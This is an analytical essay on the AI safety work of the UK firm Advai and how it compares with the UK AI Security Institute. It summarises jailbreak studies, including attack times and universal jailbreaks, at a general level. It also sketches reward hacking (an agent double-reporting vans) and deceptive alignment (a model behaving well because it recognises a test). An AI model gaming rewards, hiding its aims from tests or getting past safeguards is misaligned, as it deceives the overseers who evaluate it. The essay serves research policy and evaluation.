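Advai has probably contributed a little to AI safety research, but has published hardly anything that other researchers could use. It has studied language models for the government, and has worked with the University of York to study groups of AI agents. Neither project seems to have produced a paper. Defence money did not pay for either, so Advai's defence contracts helped only indirectly, by building up the company.

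The answer also depends on what "AI safety" means. Some people use the term to mean that a deployed system performs reliably, so a detector that misses fewer vans in fog is safer. Others mean preventing severe harm from highly capable general systems, such as the most advanced language models. A terrorist might use one to plan an attack, or the system might pursue aims that its developers never intended. A van detector can contribute to somebody's death, but not in either of these ways, because it doesn't plan.

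Most of Advai's documented work concerns reliable performance. Its 2023 grant from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, paid for test environments for computer vision. Carruthers says the project was meant to prevent unexpected failures that could lead to poor performance, damaged reputations or trouble with regulators. Advai files an article about Apple's inaccurate news summaries under "AI Safety". Sully said in October 2023 that AI safety and security had been the company's main focus for three years, but he was probably using "AI safety" in a broad sense that includes reliability, since Advai's known projects until then had mostly involved computer vision.

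### Eight weeks of work around the AI Safety Summit

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a government team set up in 2023, with an initial £100 million, to study the risks of the most advanced AI. That October it announced contracts with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. According to SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), a copy of the government's announcement, the contracts covered how AI could improve human capabilities in specialised fields, and "risks around current safeguards". The announcement did not specify which company would do what.

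Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, says Advai and the Taskforce would explore the limitations and vulnerabilities of large language models and their implications for security. This sounds more like the work on safeguards. According to Government Transformation's *Frontier AI Taskforce creates safety research team*, the findings were to feed into roundtable discussions with government, civil society groups and others.

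A £122,870 contract that ran from 25 September to 20 November 2023 probably paid for this work. Contracts Finder (2023) describes it as "Research into AI Safety regarding a unique capability Advai have" and does not mention the Taskforce. The buyer's contact address belongs to the energy department, but Find Tender's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) shows that this department shared a commercial team with the science department, the Taskforce's parent. The link is an inference from the dates, supplier and subject, which all fit.

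If this was the Taskforce contract, it paid Advai about £15,000 a week, compared with about £9,000 a week from the two Dstl contracts. The government awarded it directly, without a competition, which suggests that the buyer thought nobody else could do the work, was in a hurry before the AI Safety Summit in early November, or both. There is no public explanation of what the "unique capability" was.

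The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) lists Advai as a partner in its second progress report but doesn't describe Advai's work. It does say that it was working with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether language models might deceive people, on the potential loss of human control over AI. Advai may have worked on misuse instead, which would also count as AI safety in the narrower sense.

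The Taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations for the summit, covering misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Advai's contract was about two-thirds over by the time of the summit, so the demonstrations could have included its results. Neither Advai nor the Taskforce appears to have published the results or said whether they were included.

### Did the work continue under AISI?

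In November 2023 the government put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Sully had said he hoped for "an enduring relationship" with the Taskforce, but there is no public sign of one. The partnerships page of Advai's *Company News* has 13 entries after the Taskforce announcement, up to November 2025, and none is about new work for AISI. One entry announces that Advai joined a trade association, so the company would probably have announced an AISI contract too if it had been allowed to.

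One likely reason is that the institute hired its own experts and, with its own laboratory, needed less outside help than it had as a small team preparing for a summit. AISI's *Third progress report* says that the institute had hired 23 researchers since October and begun testing advanced systems before their release.

AISI still buys outside research, some of it close to Advai's field. In November 2024, Faculty won a £298,630 contract to improve AISI's threat models and its classification of safeguards and attacks, according to DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). Rethink Priorities UK won a £5 million contract for research and evaluations, listed in Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. Advai may not have wanted either contract, and it could have worked on one as a subcontractor.

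AISI could also have paid Advai in other ways. A company called Smarter Society runs a £2.3 million fund through which AISI buys outside evaluations, according to Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*. AISI also buys research on narrower subjects, including a £348,959 project on AI in critical national infrastructure, which Contracts Finder (2026) lists as running from January to July 2026. Public records support the claim that Advai worked with the Taskforce in 2023, but not that it is a continuing partner of AISI.

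### Ants, agents and the University of York

Advai's partnership with York is the clearest example of its research that might interest safety researchers outside defence. Innovate UK, part of UK Research and Innovation, funded it as a Knowledge Transfer Partnership, a scheme that places a researcher in a company. Carruthers (2023), in *Awarded an Innovate UK KTP scheme*, says the aim was an automated platform for testing and assuring AI systems. That is a commercial product, so the partnership could have succeeded even if it produced no papers.

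The three-year post went to Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants for his doctorate at Princeton. Army ants join their bodies to build bridges that no single ant has planned, and Lutz worries that many simple AI agents could likewise produce complicated and destructive behaviour that nobody designed (Carruthers, 2024, *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety*). This concern relates more closely to preventing severe harm than anything else in Advai's public work.

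One of the first experiments was a version of the children's game Broken Telephone, played by 8 to 16 agents built on language models. One agent starts with the true answer to a question, and the others guess at random. In each round the agents discuss the question in pairs, then change partners. If every agent recognised the true answer and passed it on, the number of agents with it could double each round, so 16 agents would need at least four rounds. Instead, Lutz and his colleagues saw several false answers spread quickly.

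A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that all 16 agents start with different answers, that they cannot tell knowledge from guesswork, and that each pair settles on one of its two answers by tossing a coin. Nothing distinguishes the true answer from the other 15, so the group will eventually agree on it one time in 16. It would be useful to know how much better than this the language models did, but Carruthers does not give that figure, or the model, the questions or the number of rounds. He mentions "promising mitigation strategies" without describing any.

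Other researchers have since published fuller results on the same subject. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes groups of agents that had to work out what had happened in a story. Each of three language models played 120 stories twice, once with honest agents and once with a deceiver in the group. Most of the agents voted for the truth at the final checkpoint in 72.5 per cent of runs without a deceiver and 14.2 per cent of runs with one, even though the deceiver's vote did not count. Grok-4.5 did best of the three models without a deceiver and worst with one, so a test with only honest agents would have been a poor guide to which model to trust.

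*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to the York experiment, because no agent tries to deceive the others. It compares groups that vote with groups that must reach consensus, and varies how many agents start with false information. Advai and York could have contributed early to this research if they had published their method and figures in 2024.

York was also supposed to get a review of its AMLAS framework (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), based on Advai's experience with clients. AMLAS is a method for building a safety case for the parts of a system that use machine learning. The review could be valuable because frameworks written in universities do not always work under a customer's deadline. The partnership does not appear to have published the review or any other paper. Lutz had started by June 2024, so the three years may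 not end until 2027, and results could still appear.

### The Turing Institute and public standards

DASA credits Advai with contributing to "the Turing Institute's framework for AI security". This probably means a January 2024 report by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald on how national security bodies can assure AI they buy from outside suppliers. Carruthers (2024), in *Expert Contributor to Alan Turing Institute Report*, says the report compares three ways of documenting an AI system and recommends a template for a "system card". A supplier would use the card to describe the system's properties in terms a non-expert could follow.

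Carruthers calls Advai an expert contributor but does not say what it contributed, which might have been an interview, comments on a draft or technical evidence. Karner and colleagues build on the report and use its definition of AI assurance. Advai therefore had some part in research that others have used, although nobody outside the project can tell how large a part.

Under the definition, a system should do everything it is supposed to do "and nothing it should not do". In principle, that covers a system with unintended aims. But a supplier can only record the problems it knows about, so a system card would be little help if a model concealed them.

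DASA also says Advai has influenced national policy and standards, but it names no policy or standard that changed. A better-documented example is a safety benchmark for language models from MLCommons, an industry group that develops public tests. Carruthers (2024), in *Damian Ruck contributes to new AI Safety benchmark*, says Ruck drew on his experience of Advai's projects when he helped develop it. Vidgen, Agrawal and Akinwande (2024) and 93 co-authors published the first version in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. With so many contributors, it is hard to know how much difference Ruck made, but anyone can read and criticise the result.

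MLCommons has since added a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. It measures how much less safe a model is under attack than in normal use. If a model gave safe answers to 95 per cent of ordinary prompts and 70 per cent of attacking ones, the gap would be 25 points. This is much the same comparison as testing a van detector on clean pictures and then on altered ones. There is no sign that Advai worked on this benchmark, but the similarity suggests that Advai's kind of testing is relevant to general AI.

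### Tools and people

Advai could also contribute by releasing software, but its policy is to let only clients use its library of attacks. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also works in security but has published Bailo, a tool for storing AI models with their documentation and putting them through technical and policy reviews. Karner and colleagues cite it as an example of an intelligence agency sharing its assurance tools with a wider community. Advai presumably also has some software that, like Bailo, reveals nothing about how to attack a particular model.

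The University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, confirms that Advai has used its machines to run models on very large datasets. EPCC's *Supercharging AI through an innovative data partnership* (2025), which introduces a podcast about this work, is evidence that Advai has the computing power for serious research, but it includes no findings.

People who change jobs can carry knowledge between organisations even when their employers publish nothing. The documented moves are mostly into Advai, such as Lutz's from academia. The Taskforce and AISI have announced recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Humane Intelligence and the University of Oxford, but none from Advai. Such announcements usually cover only senior people, so an engineer who moved from Advai to AISI could easily have gone unmentioned.

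### How AISI's evaluations compare

AISI is the natural comparison, because it tests other organisations' models and also has good reasons for secrecy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years, in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology. Many of these tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody with a dangerous experiment. Advai mostly tests whether a model keeps doing its job. A model that gets better at chemistry may be more dangerous by AISI's measure, while a detector that gets better at finding vans has simply improved by Advai's. (Somebody in the van might disagree.)

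AISI's tests of safeguards are closer to Advai's work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's attackers got past the safeguards of every advanced model they tested. Advai makes a similar claim about its own attacks, but Davies also reports how long AISI's attacks took. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours.

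These times are much more useful than a record of never having failed, because if every model can be broken, a buyer needs to know which ones take the most effort to break. Advai could likewise report how many hours a skilled attacker needs to design a pattern that hides a van from a detector, without revealing the pattern.

The table compares some of AISI's work with Advai's:

| Work | Subject | Method | What is public |
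|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, trends report | More than 30 advanced systems | Various tests of capabilities and safeguards | Trends across the systems |
| Davies, jailbreaks | Safeguards of advanced models | Attacks, timed until one succeeds | Times and success rates |
| AISI, RealityTest, June 2026 | Whether AI systems admit what they are when asked | Realistic questions in five languages, by text and speech | A benchmark |
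| Advai for the Taskforce, 2023 | Weaknesses of language models | Not disclosed | The general subject |
| Advai with York, 2024 | False answers spreading among agents | Rounds of one-to-one discussion | An outline, with no figures |
| Advai for the National Cyber Security Centre | Five object detectors | Small changes to every pixel | Charts and part of the method |

AISI does not publish everything either, and a full account of how to get biological advice out of a model would be dangerous. But it releases software that lets other people run their own tests. It had already published a toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it said it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations.

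AISI also funds research very different from Advai's usual work. In February 2026, it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

### Do the skills carry over to general AI?

Advai's leaders told DASA that their work on robustness gave them "a huge advantage" when language models took off, and DASA says the early insights "transferred directly" to language model security. Neither gives an example, and both have an interest in the claim, but independent research gives it some support. Davies found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. If greater ability alone does not make models secure, developers will keep needing people who are good at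 attacking them.

Researchers at York have made a related case for borrowing methods from older industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan examine how safety cases, which engineers have long used for safety-critical systems, should work for the most advanced AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) discusses both self-driving cars and large language models, and its examples include the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. On this view, someone who has learned to define a failure, measure it and use the result to make a deployment decision can do the same for a general system.

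Experience of handling secret material should also help. Tests for biological or cyber misuse can produce answers that nobody should publish, and a company with security-cleared staff and secure premises is used to protecting such material. The advantage is modest, since AISI and the large AI developers have had to learn to do the same.

The main objection is that researchers learn little about whether a more capable system has the right aims by fooling a detector. Suppose an AI agent runs a group of drones, and its developers reward it for each van it reports. It might learn to report the same van twice. It would do this in fog and in sunshine, so it would pass a test of consistency, and making it more robust would only make it double-count more reliably.

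A capable system might also behave well because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research looks for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A pixel attack on a van detector would not reveal this, because the detector has no aims to hide. Apollo does not seem to have commented on Advai's work, but the Taskforce treated loss of control as a separate subject and used a different specialist for it.

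The objection is convincing for loss of control but much weaker for misuse. Someone trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot is an attacker in the ordinary sense, so Advai's search for suffixes that defeat a model's safeguards is directly relevant. For a model that may be hiding its aims, Advai's most useful contribution would probably be its habit of assuming that an opponent knows about the test and will adapt to it. Advai would still need new methods to test such a model, and its public work does not include any.

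Secrecy limits even the skills that carry over. Karner and colleagues found that barriers to sharing information left defence and security organisations unaware of good assurance practice elsewhere in government. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to release their code for much the same reason. A result kept by one customer may help that customer a great deal, but nobody else can check it or improve on it.

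But a finding can be useful without being published. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting weaknesses to AI developers. One of its writers had found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two of four advanced models. A developer told privately about such a weakness can fix it before many people learn how to use it.

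Advai's work in 2023 may have helped AI developers strengthen their safeguards. The Taskforce was arranging early access to the leading companies' models at the time, so it was well placed to pass on anything Advai found. A developer could have acted on such findings without telling the public or Advai.
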